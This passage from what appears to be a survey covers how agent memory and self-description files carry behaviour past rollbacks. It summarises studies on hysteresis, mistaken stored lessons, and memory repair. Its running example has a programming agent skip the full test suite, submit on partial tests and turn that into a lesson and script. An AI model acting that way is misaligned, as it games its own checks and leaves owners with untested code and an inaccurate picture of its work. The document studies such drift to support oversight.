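The first conversation happens only once, but the owner can later change nearly everything it settled. She can edit the files in OpenClaw's settings, and according to OpenClaw's *User model*, changes to USER.md take effect on later turns even in a session already running. When a preference changes, OpenClaw's *USER template* has the agent mark the old entry as superseded and rewrite the current one, so that contradictory preferences aren't both active.

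She can also restore older versions, if she has kept them. OpenClaw recommends storing the workspace in a private repository under Git, a program that records versions of files. If Git is installed, OpenClaw automatically sets up a repository for each new workspace. But it doesn't save versions automatically, so an owner who has never asked for one may have nothing to restore.

Some changes are less complete than they look. An owner who edits the name in IDENTITY.md but doesn't run the registration command will still see the old name in her messaging apps. OpenClaw's release notes explain that the command "openclaw memory reset" discards only the search index, which the software can rebuild, and keeps the memory files and past conversations. The agent can therefore still find everything it wrote down before the reset.

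An agent's early setup can carry over when its owner switches to another agent system. Nous Research's *Openclaw Migration* provides a tool that copies an OpenClaw agent's soul file, memories, skills and list of permitted commands into Hermes Agent, a rival system. An owner who uses it could keep a rule from her first evening with OpenClaw even after uninstalling OpenClaw.

Outsiders can also alter such files, so a line in SOUL.md need not have come from either the owner or the agent.

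The files probably don't have a critical period in the strict sense, since an ordinary text edit can reverse what the first conversation wrote. It is less certain that the agent's behavior changes back with the text. The AI researcher Goertzel argues in *Goals That Grow Back* that some agents can regenerate a goal after someone deletes the explicit record of it, because the goal has spread through their long-term memory. He finds his own OpenClaw agents much less prone to this, since their memory guides their thinking in a more limited way. This is one developer's opinion of his own systems, but it suggests that an old instruction might persist in memory after someone edits the file.

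### Five layers, and a score for how hard each is to govern

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, takes up the same concern and divides a changing agent into five layers:

1. *Pretraining* gives the model its general abilities.
2. *Post-training alignment* sets its default behavior, including what it refuses to do.
3. *Self-narrative* is the agent's written description of itself, such as SOUL.md.
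4. *Memory* includes what the agent stores and how it decides what is worth storing.
5. *Weight modification* covers any further training that the agent's own behavior contributes to.

Anyone can read an agent's self-description and compare it with last month's. A reviewer can also read a memory, but it is harder to tell how strongly that memory will affect a future decision. Changes to the weights are visible mostly through behavior. Tallam argues that the layers that matter most are therefore the hardest to inspect. The list omits several carriers that an OpenClaw owner would also have to deal with, including the agent's finished work and its users' habits.

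Changes in one layer can spread to others. A new self-description affects what the agent notices, which affects what it stores, and a company might later train the model on the stored material. Tallam calls this a ratchet, after the wheel that turns only one way. An overseer can undo most of the change by restoring the old self-description before the change spreads. After that, restoring the text leaves the changes in other layers in place.

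To compare the layers, Tallam gives each a "governance load":

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the agent's later behavior, r is how easy a change is to reverse, and o is how easy a change is to observe. All four run from 0 to 1. The 0.05 keeps the result from becoming enormous when o is close to 0.

| Layer | Change (μ) | Effect (c) | Reversibility (r) | Observability (o) | Load (g) |
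|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight modification | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

For memory, the calculation is

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 ≈ 0.61

and for the self-description it is

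1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 0.02

On these figures, memory is about 25 times as hard to govern as the self-description, although the self-description changes more often. Tallam makes clear that the inputs are illustrative. Nobody measured them, and small practical differences can change them a lot. If an OpenClaw owner saves a version of the whole workspace after every session, she can restore the memory files as exactly as the soul file. Raising the reversibility of memory from 0.35 to 0.95 to reflect this would cut its load from 0.61 to about 0.05. The formula helps show which properties matter and how they combine, but the ranking of the layers depends on the agent and how its owner maintains it.

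### Careful, decisive, and careful again

Tallam then tested whether restoring an agent's self-description also restores its behavior. The original self-description called for a careful, thorough agent. When the stakes were meaningful, the agent was supposed to prefer clarifying questions, explicit tradeoffs and limited recommendations, and to be open about what it did not know. The edited version called for a concise, decisive agent that took the shortest path to a useful recommendation and left out caveats unless absolutely necessary.

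In two of the four conditions, the agent first went through a training phase under the edited self-description. It received five messages from a user whose team disliked long analysis, rewarded people who moved quickly, and wanted the most likely answer without a list of possibilities. One message asked the agent to keep in mind that the team valued "speed and momentum" more than a complete first answer. The agent decided whether to store these interactions.

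Every agent then faced five tasks with no clearly right answer:

- what a security team should do in the next 30 minutes about an urgent patch, given incomplete data and a large customer whose systems had broken in earlier emergency updates
- what to recommend about an odd-looking payment that was too small to trigger the usual manual check
- what to tell a customer about a possible data exposure whose extent nobody yet knew
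- whether to approve a vendor contract that day despite a vague clause about liability
- whether to release a quick fix that an engineer had barely tested

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, and the larger GPT-4.1 scored them from 1 to 7. For each score, GPT-4.1 received the task, the answer and the self-description then in use. The main score, trait strength, measured how closely an answer fit the decisive style of the edited self-description.

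| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Action bias | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Trait strength | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Kept | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful again | Kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

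The edit and the training phase together raised trait strength from 2.0 to 7.0, a change of 5.0 points. After Tallam restored the careful self-description, the score was still 5.4, which is 3.4 points above the control. The share of the change that remained is the hysteresis ratio, a term borrowed from physics, where iron can stay partly magnetized after someone switches off the magnetic field:

H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

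About two-thirds of the shift toward decisiveness remained after the rollback. So did 65% of the shift in action bias and 94% of the shift in both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a favorable score. The fit between the agent's answers and its self-description fell from 7.0 to 3.6. A reviewer who read only the restored file would have expected a careful agent, but on average the agent's answers were closer to the decisive style than to the control's.

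The finding also suggests a correction to the governance load. Tallam rated a self-description 0.95 for reversibility, which is fair for the text, but restoring the text reversed only 32% of the change in behavior. Replacing 0.95 with 0.32 in the formula raises the self-description's load from 0.02 to 0.32. The formula treats each layer separately, so it understates how hard a visible layer is to govern once other layers hold related material.

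### How precise the ratio is

The averages are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if the agent answered each of the five tasks once in each condition. In that case, a one-point change in the score for one answer would move the average by 0.2 and the ratio by about 0.04. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes counting a change in behavior as drift only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. The rule is meant for agents that switch models, but it would help here too. A gap of 3.4 points on a seven-point scale would probably exceed that variation, but a second run might well give a ratio noticeably different from 0.68.

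The ratio may also be too large because the scale stops at 7.0. The edit alone already took trait strength to that score, so the training phase could not raise it further. If the agent with both the edit and the memory was really more decisive than the agent with the edit alone, the denominator is too small. The result is also less certain because the model and the judge come from the same family and may reflect similar standards for a careful answer.

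### Leftover habit, or a standing request

A more serious difficulty is that the agent's memories recorded a user's stated wishes, which the user never withdrew. After the rollback, the agent had a description of itself as careful and a record of a team that wanted quick answers with few caveats. A careful human consultant with the same client would probably write shorter memos too. Some of the behavior may therefore have persisted because the agent was following a request that still applied.

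The answers were still unacceptable. The restored self-description warned against dropping important uncertainties for speed, and the low score for fit suggests that the agent often did so. But an agent that gives too much weight to one of two current instructions needs clearer priorities between its files, whereas one that still follows an abandoned instruction needs a deeper cleanup.

The edited self-description and the five messages pushed the agent's behavior in the same direction, but Tallam reversed only the self-description. When tested, the control and the reverted agent had the same self-description and differed only in memory, so the remaining 3.4 points measure the effect of that memory on a careful agent. They are not evidence that the edit contributed to the difference.

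A fifth condition could have shown this by giving the same five messages to an agent that kept the careful self-description throughout. If this agent also scored 5.4, the remaining effect would come entirely from the user's messages rather than the period of decisiveness. If it scored 2.5, the edit must have changed what the edited agent chose to store or how it worded those notes, because the edit could not have influenced the later answers any other way.

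No condition both restored the self-description and cleared the memory. An agent with both changes would have had the same input as the control, so its answers could have differed only by chance. Clearing memories selectively would be more informative. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares an agent's run with a second run in which a particular memory is neutralized, looking at both the next action and the later consequences. It attributes a violation to the memory only if neutralizing the memory makes the violation disappear. This method could separate the effect of the plain request for speed from the effects of other notes the agent had made.

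*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) provides better evidence that the content of memories can change behavior. It compared agents with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories in five trials of each scenario. To remove the effect of having more text in the context, it subtracted the rate of degraded tool calls under neutral memories from the rate under biased ones. Every model tested still drifted, and a small fraction of biased memories could do nearly as much damage as a full set. Tallam's explanation is therefore plausible, although the four conditions can't isolate it. Errors can also persist after the record they came from is deleted, which would make such cleanups harder than clearing a few notes.

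### A second trial with two companies' models

On April 18, 2026, Tallam ran a pilot that dealt with two of these weaknesses. It used ten new tasks and two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and produced 240 answers. A program, rather than a model acting as judge, measured how far each answer was from the control's answer to the same task. It first counted the character edits needed to turn one into the other, then compared their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

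The ratio was now the reverted answers' distance from the control divided by the distance from the control of the answers given under both the edit and the memory. With distance measured by meaning, the ratio averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With distance measured by character edits, it was 0.92 and 0.95. All four were well above the 0.30 threshold Tallam had set two days earlier.

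These figures are weaker confirmation than they look, because Tallam gave the agent a fixed memory instead of letting it build one up by working under the edited self-description. That memory was a set of 50 short technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks so that they wouldn't hint at how the agent should behave. As Tallam describes the conditions, the reverted agent saw the original self-description and these 50 items, which is exactly the text it would have seen if the edit had never happened.

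The distance between the reverted agent and the control therefore measures how much 50 unrelated items change an agent's answers, not a lasting effect of the edit. For GPT-4o mini, adding the items to the original self-description moved the answers a semantic distance of 0.149 from the control, almost as far as the edit alone did (0.153). For Claude Haiku 4.5, the items moved the answers farther than the edit did (0.145 against 0.130). The reverted GPT-4o mini also wrote shorter answers than the control, averaging 575 characters instead of 1,580, perhaps because it copied the brevity of the items.

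Tallam draws a milder conclusion, that the pilot cannot distinguish a lasting effect of the edit from a general sensitivity to changed context. A planned study of 2,700 answers adds a condition with the memory cleared and another with meaningless filler of the same length. These would help show whether the memory's content matters, but not whether the edit had a lasting effect, because none of the six planned conditions builds up a memory under the original self-description.

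### One edit, made at the start

Tallam's first experiment still shows that a shallow rollback can fail. After restoring SOUL.md, an owner may wrongly assume that the agent is back to normal when its memory still holds conflicting instructions. This is true even if the whole effect came from the agent obeying instructions, because the owner may not know which requests it has stored.

The experiment provides no evidence that early exposure matters more than late exposure, since no agent received the edit after a period of ordinary work. A late condition would give an agent some months of ordinary work before the edited self-description and the five messages. Those messages might count for less among hundreds of other memories, as ten blue balls did in a full urn, or for more if the harness favored recent notes.

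The ratchet is also untested. Tallam predicts that a rollback works less well the longer an overseer delays it, and relies partly on that prediction in advising how often to review agents. But the experiment used only one delay, of five messages. Restoring a second group after one message and a third after fifty would show whether the ratio rises with the delay, and how quickly.

Finally, the agents went straight from the rollback to the five test tasks, so the delay d in the crossed test's notation was zero. An agent that worked for a careful owner for 40 sessions before the tests would collect new memories of a different kind, and might answer the question about the barely tested fix much as the control did.

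## Mistaken lessons in agents' memory, and when deleting them stops working

Tallam's agents kept notes on what a user wanted, and those notes still influenced their answers after the old self-description was restored. Many agents also write lessons from their own work, which no user asked for and which can be wrong from the start.

### From one episode to a rule

Suppose a programming agent fixes a bug, and the program's full test suite (all its automatic checks) freezes because the machine is briefly overloaded.

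1. The agent stops the suite, runs only the tests for the file it changed, sees them pass and submits its work.
2. The harness saves a record of the episode, including the agent's actions, their results and whether the task succeeded.
3. The model reads the record and writes a lesson: "The full test suite freezes. Run only the tests for the changed file."
4. When the next task arrives, the harness looks for stored items that resemble it and copies the closest ones into the context.
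5. The agent follows the lesson, its few tests pass, and the harness saves another successful record.
6. Some tasks later, the model reads several of these records together and writes a new lesson from them.

The model makes the error at step 3, when it mistakes a temporary fault for a permanent one. At step 5, the error seems better supported than it is, because a successful record makes partial testing look sufficient. At step 6, the error can carry over into a second lesson, even if the model no longer sees the first.

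### Agents that follow their own examples

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler loop, in which agents stored past tasks and answers but did not write lessons from them. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini.

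Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's answer resembled the retrieved answer. They call this *experience-following*. It helps when the retrieved answer is right but spreads errors when that answer is wrong, so they compared four rules for what to store. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records.

| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
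|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that pass a check against the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The driving agent that stored everything ended with 2,125 records and did worse than it had with its original 180. To find out how much of the loss came from errors in the records, Xiong and colleagues gave a second version of each agent the same retrieved tasks with the stored answers corrected. The gap between the ordinary and error-free versions widened over time when the agent stored everything, and also when a language model chose what to store. It gradually closed when records had to pass the strict check. Because only the stored answers differed, this is good evidence that errors in memory cause further errors. The strict check is hard to use in practice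 because it needs the correct answers.

Flawed examples at launch can also do harm without any copying. Adding noise to the driving agent's starting records made its performance drop quickly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new. The researchers did not add the same noise later, so this doesn't show that early flaws do more harm than later ones.

Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the strict check was the judge. With a language model as judge, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because an unreliable judge can delete useful records.

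### How an agent writes the same error again

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways an error can persist. In *propagation*, the agent retrieves a faulty lesson and acts on it, as in steps 4 and 5 above. In *reproduction*, the model reads records of those actions and writes the error into a new lesson, as in step 6. Deleting the first lesson stops its propagation, but the model may still reproduce the error from the records.

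They split reproduction into three probabilities. On an occasion when the model writes a lesson, let q be the chance that its source records include work done with a faulty lesson in the context. Let α be the chance that the new lesson is then faulty too, and η the chance that the harness stores it. The probability of adding a faulty lesson in this way is

q × α × η

If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one in ten lesson-writing occasions adds another faulty lesson. Deleting the original lesson leaves the old records in place, so it doesn't by itself lower q. Excluding those records would lower q, and screening new lessons would lower η.

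Their own remedy, *anti-persistence*, despite its name, keeps the raw records and outcomes but stores no lessons. Before each task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or uses them to write temporary guidance, such as a plan based on successes or warnings based on failures. It discards the guidance after the task.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and elementary science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the researchers then froze its memory and measured its success on other tasks.

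| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Raw records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Raw records only | 53.5% |
| Raw records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |

A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent stored its guidance or discarded it. Discarding it raised success in all four settings tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama-4-Scout on household chores, where success rose from 26.7% to 54.7%.

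These results show that storing guidance hurt the agents in those settings, but not necessarily because the agents reproduced errors. The stored lessons may also have been too specific, or have taken up space that the agent could have used for better records. To test for reproduced errors, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if tasks that used it succeeded at least five points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were themselves flagged more often, by up to 55 points. Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because a lesson retrieved mainly for hard tasks would look bad, and so would a later lesson written from those tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as an association.

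They did not run an experiment in which they deleted a faulty lesson and watched what followed. Instead, they worked out what a deletion leaves behind. Let S be the stored lessons, D the descendants of a faulty lesson, M the raw records and R whatever the overseer deletes. After the deletion,

S⁺ = S \ R  D⁺ = D \ R  M⁺ = M

where the backslash means "without." If R contains only the original lesson, all its descendants and all the records remain. But an overseer can delete the descendants too, and Wang and colleagues note that the remaining influence need not be irreversible. Their argument explains why a late deletion may fail, without establishing when that starts to happen.

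AutoRefine, a system that regularly deletes its lowest-scoring lessons, beat ordinary lesson storage in one of six tested settings, tied in one and did worse in four. It also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so the comparison can't show whether the deletions helped or hurt.

Anti-persistence reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the programming agent had nine records of successful partial testing, it could write temporary guidance before every task telling itself to test partially, and there would be no stored lesson to delete.

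### Rules written from bad luck

The programming agent's lesson started with a coincidence. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether models turn coincidences into lessons that change a later choice. He set up 256 imaginary workplaces, each with a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log showed that one tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of past runs and the other in 50 to 70%.

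In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run, following an existing memory system's instructions. A new session of the same model then received the log, the lesson and a report of the failure, and chose a tool for the next run.

Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with this lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note. The log and the failure report were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the lesson. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

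Some of these choices were defensible, since a recent failure may mean that a tool is currently broken. In half of the workplaces, the log ruled this out with a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect there was about 4 points, compared with 18 points in the other half. Lessons from lucky successes did much less damage. After the worse tool happened to succeed, the model chose it again 0.4% of the time with the resulting lesson and 0.3% of the time with the irrelevant note.

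The failure lessons did not make the models favor the worse tool in general. When Nakayashiki paired the same lessons with a report that the better tool had just succeeded, the models chose the worse one only 0.2% of the time. A lesson like this might therefore have no effect until the better tool fails again. The experiment tested only one lesson, read once, so it can't show whether such lessons accumulate.

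Changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced the problem. The worse tool's share fell from 11.6% to 7.5% when the instructions included a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. It fell to 3.1% when the model received the same instructions after successes as after failures and could answer that nothing needed to change.

### True lessons that go out of date

A lesson can also be right when the agent writes it and become wrong later. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks in which the correct way to use a tool reversed without warning. After the reversal, an agent that only ever added to its memory succeeded 21.0% of the time, about a third less often than an agent with no memory (30.9%), because its memory was out of date.

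A third agent, which replaced old entries with newer ones, also reached only 21.0%. It saved an entry only after a success, and following the old entry made successes rare. An agent that retired entries once new evidence contradicted them reached 95.0%.

These figures come from programs that used memory according to fixed rules, without a language model. They show how much damage old entries can do to an agent that relies on them, but a language model might detect that an entry no longer works. The 95.0% figure also depends on clear labels, which let the program match entries about the same thing.

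The retirement rule has a detail that matters for early lessons. It scores an entry with s successes and f failures as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and retires it if the score drops below 0.3 after at least five outcomes. Under this condition alone, an entry with two past successes would need seven failures before it was gone, and an entry with 20 would need 49. Like the early balls in the urn, an old entry with a long record would be harder to outweigh. Zhou and colleagues avoid this with a second condition, which retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 34%, however well it did before. The harness keeps retired entries in an archive that the agent doesn't ordinarily search, so an overseer can still inspect them.

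Deleting mistaken lessons works only if the agent learns that something has failed. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes how an agent's searches keep returning old notes when data changes in another application and the agent isn't notified.

### Correcting the source and leaving the conclusions

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of corrections in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* Their agent monitored an imaginary supply chain. It received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored its answers to yes-or-no questions about them. It then used those answers to reach further conclusions. The researchers waited 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps after each wrong fact arrived before replacing it with the true one.

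Correcting the fact left the conclusions already in memory unchanged. On questions where an outdated conclusion was still present, the agent was right 90.7% of the time, and 99.6% once the researchers removed it. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the drop in accuracy came from the conclusion's content.

The longer the delay, the further a correction of the fact alone fell behind a repair that also covered the conclusions, because the agent had drawn more conclusions from the wrong fact. At 20 steps, the difference was 0.22 errors per episode with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and 0.14 with a DeepSeek model. The length of the chain of reasoning mattered even more. These are Luna's errors per episode after a 20-step delay:

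| Length of the chain | No repair of conclusions | Repair of traced conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Because of the delay, an overseer could no longer correct the agent by changing a fact alone, but a more thorough correction still worked.

For the thorough repair, the harness records which stored items support each conclusion. After a correction, it follows the links from the corrected item, withdraws every conclusion they lead to, and has the model redo each one from current facts. The links can be incomplete. Suppose the agent concludes that a shipment will be late if the port is closed or the carrier is full, and both are true. A link to the port is enough, because the conclusion holds while the port is closed, even if the carrier has room. If the port reopens, the harness follows the link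 and the model checks both conditions again.

When a language model chose the links, repair reached at least 95% of the outdated conclusions. This held even in the longest chains, where the links covered only about half of everything downstream of the corrected facts. With random links of the same number and accuracy, repair reached about two-thirds. The overseer's work was easier than it would normally be because a program had a record of which facts were wrong and when to correct them. Chae and colleagues leave free-form summaries to future work.

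This kind of repair is most likely to fail when a system summarizes its memory. Ding and colleagues point out that condensing records into summaries may destroy the links that a later deletion would have to follow. If a routine process summarizes the memory overnight, the owner could lose the ability to make a thorough repair, even if the error is only a day old.

Ordinary memory systems produce many such copies. In one run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. The paper also reports that one version of mem0, a widely known memory program, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes first withdrawing everything that came from a faulty item, then restoring only the repaired entries that pass a check. The agent may lack some useful memories in the meantime, but it doesn't act on the faulty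 ones.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

An overseer has less to trace if a faulty lesson never enters memory. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) temporarily give the agent a lesson and run three sets of tests. By default, they use eight tasks to check whether the lesson helps where it should, 16 to look for situations where it misleads the agent, and 16 to check whether the agent can still do what it could before.

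In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped on the intended tasks, because they failed elsewhere. An agent that kept every lesson that seemed to help would have stored these too. On average, these 101 lessons failed 22.8% of the tests designed to mislead the agent, compared with 1.3% for the stored lessons.

When Tang and colleagues left out the misleading cases, the share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Success on website tasks fell only from 39.8% to 37.4%, so an owner who watched only the success rate might not notice how many harmful lessons the agent was storing. In an earlier analysis, broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and the researchers could repair many of the harmful lessons by limiting the situations in which the agent applied them.

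Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a quicker test in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*. They return to the decision that a lesson came from and measure how adding the lesson changes the model's probability of each action. Most of the 2,785 candidate lessons hardly changed these probabilities, and some made an action that had failed more likely. They then kept only the lessons with a clear effect in the right direction, which cut the number stored by 41% and gave 96.3% success on household chores, compared with 92.5% for the best rival method.

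The programming agent's bad lesson would probably pass the quick test, which checks whether a lesson makes behavior that appeared to succeed more likely. Partial testing had appeared to succeed, and the lesson encourages more of it. Tang and colleagues' method is more likely to catch the lesson, provided that one of the misleading cases is a change to one file that breaks another.

It isn't clear that an agent with good raw records needs stored lessons. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen lessons on the shopping tasks, the success rate of an agent that stored only lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the screened lessons to anti-persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. On a different set of 30 tasks, however, correct skills written in advance raised success from 23% to 40%. Incorrect ones lowered it to 20%, a difference of one task. An agent that discards everything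 it infers avoids the risk of mistaken lessons but also loses the benefit of reliable knowledge.

### One bad lesson, deleted at task 2 or at task 9

In one version of the programming agent example, the agent sees its stored lessons and scripts during each task but reads its raw records only in a review after every fourth task. It writes the lesson about the frozen test suite after task 1. If nobody intervenes, the review after task 4 produces a second lesson, which recommends editing a file, running its tests and submitting, and the review after task 8 produces a script that does this automatically.

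| | Owner deletes the lesson after task 2 | Owner deletes the lesson after task 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Other stored items that repeat the error | None | A lesson and a script |
| Records of partial testing | 2 | 9 |
| Code changes that skipped the full suite | 2 | 9 |
| What the agent does next | Runs the full suite | Runs the script |

After the early deletion, the agent runs the full suite on tasks 3 and 4 and finds that it works. The review after task 4 can then compare the records of these two successful full runs with those of the two partial runs.

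The late deletion changes nothing until the owner also finds and deletes the second lesson and the script, neither of which mentions a frozen test suite. If the harness recorded what each came from, she can follow the links. Otherwise, she has to recognize the mistake when she reads them. Once both are gone, the agent runs the full suite on tasks 10, 11 and 12, but its next review covers nine records of partial testing and three of full testing, so it may well write the lesson again. To prevent this, she can exclude the nine records from the review or mark them as unreliable. She should also run the full suite on the code changes from those nine tasks, since they may contain bugs.

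All of this might take her an afternoon. If she is willing to spend that long, she can still make the correction at task 9.

The counts would be the same if the agent had written the lesson after task 101 and she had deleted it after task 102 or 109, because they depend on the delay between the mistake and its correction, not on the agent's age. An early mistake could still do more damage if an almost empty memory gives the harness little else to retrieve, or if a review at task 108 could draw on a hundred records of full testing that an early review would lack. An experimenter could check this with the crossed test by planting the lesson after task 1 or task 101 and deleting it eight tasks later.

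## Task-order experiments: whether early or recent experience counts more

The order of an agent's tasks should make little difference only if its memory favors neither old records nor new ones. Several research groups have tested this by changing the order. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders. Clin, one of the agents, had the highest average score of the four in one order and the lowest in the other.

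### A probe task repeated along the way

Yang and colleagues built their main experiments around a single task, the *probe*. The agent attempts the probe, works through some other tasks, attempts the probe again, and so on. It stores experience from the other tasks but never from the probe, so it can't improve by remembering earlier attempts. Apart from chance, any change in its probe score comes from the tasks in between.

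The researchers used 120 programming tasks that each need a single reply, and 120 tasks in which the agent uses software tools over several turns of conversation. To find out which tasks help with which, they gave a model task i as an example, asked it to do task j, and compared its score S with its score without the example:

M(i, j) = S(j | i) − S(j | no example)

Three models ran every pair five times. Task i counted as helpful for task j if the average difference was positive for at least two models, and as harmful if it was negative for at least two. The researchers dropped the 14% of programming pairs on which all three models disagreed.

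A harmful task here is an example that misleads a model on one particular probe. The example itself is neither dangerous nor wrong, and it can be a good solution to a different problem. The effects also held for larger groups: sets of 3 to 12 helpful programming examples raised the score by 8.8 to 13.7 points, and sets of harmful ones lowered it by 9.9 to 15.9.

Each main sequence began with the probe, five helpful tasks as a warm-up, and the probe again. Another 100 tasks followed, with the probe repeated after every 6 to 12. Of these 100 tasks, 70% came from the probe's helpful set in a helpful history, or from its harmful set in a harmful history. The researchers built 50 sequences for each kind of history and each set of tasks, and ran every sequence five times.

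Three of their measures come from the probe alone. Call the score at the first attempt c (for cold), the score after the warm-up w (for warm), and each later score p:

forward transfer = average of (p − c)

backward transfer = average of max(0, p − w)

forgetting = average of max(0, w − p)

If c is 40, w is 60 and the later scores are 70, 50, 45 and 55, forward transfer is 15 points, backward transfer is 2.5 and forgetting is 7.5. The agent does better on the probe than when it started, but it has lost part of what it gained in the warm-up.

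Forgetting measures only drops in performance, so chance alone can produce it. Suppose an agent solves the probe on half of its attempts, regardless of what it did before. Comparing single attempts would show 25 points of forgetting and 25 points of backward transfer. Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer cancels out this effect of chance and gives the average change since the warm-up.

### What a hundred tasks did to eight agents

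The eight agents all ran on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and differed in what they stored. On the programming tasks, four of them scored lower on average than the same model without memory, and this was true after both kinds of history.

After harmful histories, every agent ended below its post-warm-up score on the programming probes. BGE-M3 RAG, which retrieves the past records most similar to the current task, declined the most, by 14.28 points. AutoSkill, which saves skills, declined by only 0.80 points. Even after mostly helpful histories, five of the eight agents fell below their post-warm-up scores.

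A decline of 14 points sounds as though the harmful tasks left the agent worse than a new one. They didn't, on average. The gain from the warm-up, w − c, equals forward transfer minus backward transfer plus forgetting, so the published averages show how much each agent had to lose. These are the figures for programming tasks with harmful histories:

| Agent | What it stores | Gain from the five helpful tasks (points) | Average gain at later probes (points) |
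|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Past records | 20.0 | 5.1 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Past records | 17.2 | 7.0 |
| Clin | Causal rules | 16.8 | 7.0 |
| SimpleMem | Compressed guidance | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| MemRL | Records rated by usefulness | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| AutoSkill | Skills | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| AWM | Workflows | −1.2 | −8.4 |
| SkillClaw | Skills | −1.2 | −4.7 |

BGE-M3 RAG gained 20 points from its five warm-up tasks, then lost about three-quarters of that gain. All six agents that benefited from the warm-up still averaged above their starting scores over the next hundred tasks. This may reflect a weak imprint of the good start, or the 30% of later tasks that were neutral or helpful may have kept scores up. No agent received its five helpful tasks late for comparison.

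The same calculation makes it harder to compare helpful and harmful histories. BGE-M3 RAG gained only 6 points from its warm-up in the helpful condition, although the warm-up tasks were supposed to be as helpful as those in the harmful condition. Yang and colleagues sampled the two sets of sequences separately, and scores on the harmful condition's probes presumably improved more with examples. Agents in that condition therefore had a larger gain to lose, so the difference between the two declines overstates the damage that harmful tasks did.

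On the tool tasks, every agent stayed within about five points of its post-warm-up score. For three agents, harmful histories lowered scores no more than helpful ones did over most of the sequence.

### Five helpful tasks and five harmful ones, in every order

A shorter experiment comes closest to the crossed test of early against late exposure. An agent attempted a programming probe, did five tasks, attempted the probe again, did five more tasks, and attempted the probe a final time. Each block of five tasks was either all helpful or all harmful. The researchers used all four orders with the same probe, in 30 matched sets of sequences, and ran each sequence five times.

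A helpful interval raised all eight agents' scores at the next probe. An initial harmful interval lowered the scores of four agents, including BGE-M3 RAG, whose score fell by 14.7 points. The other four still improved, so they learned something useful even from misleading examples.

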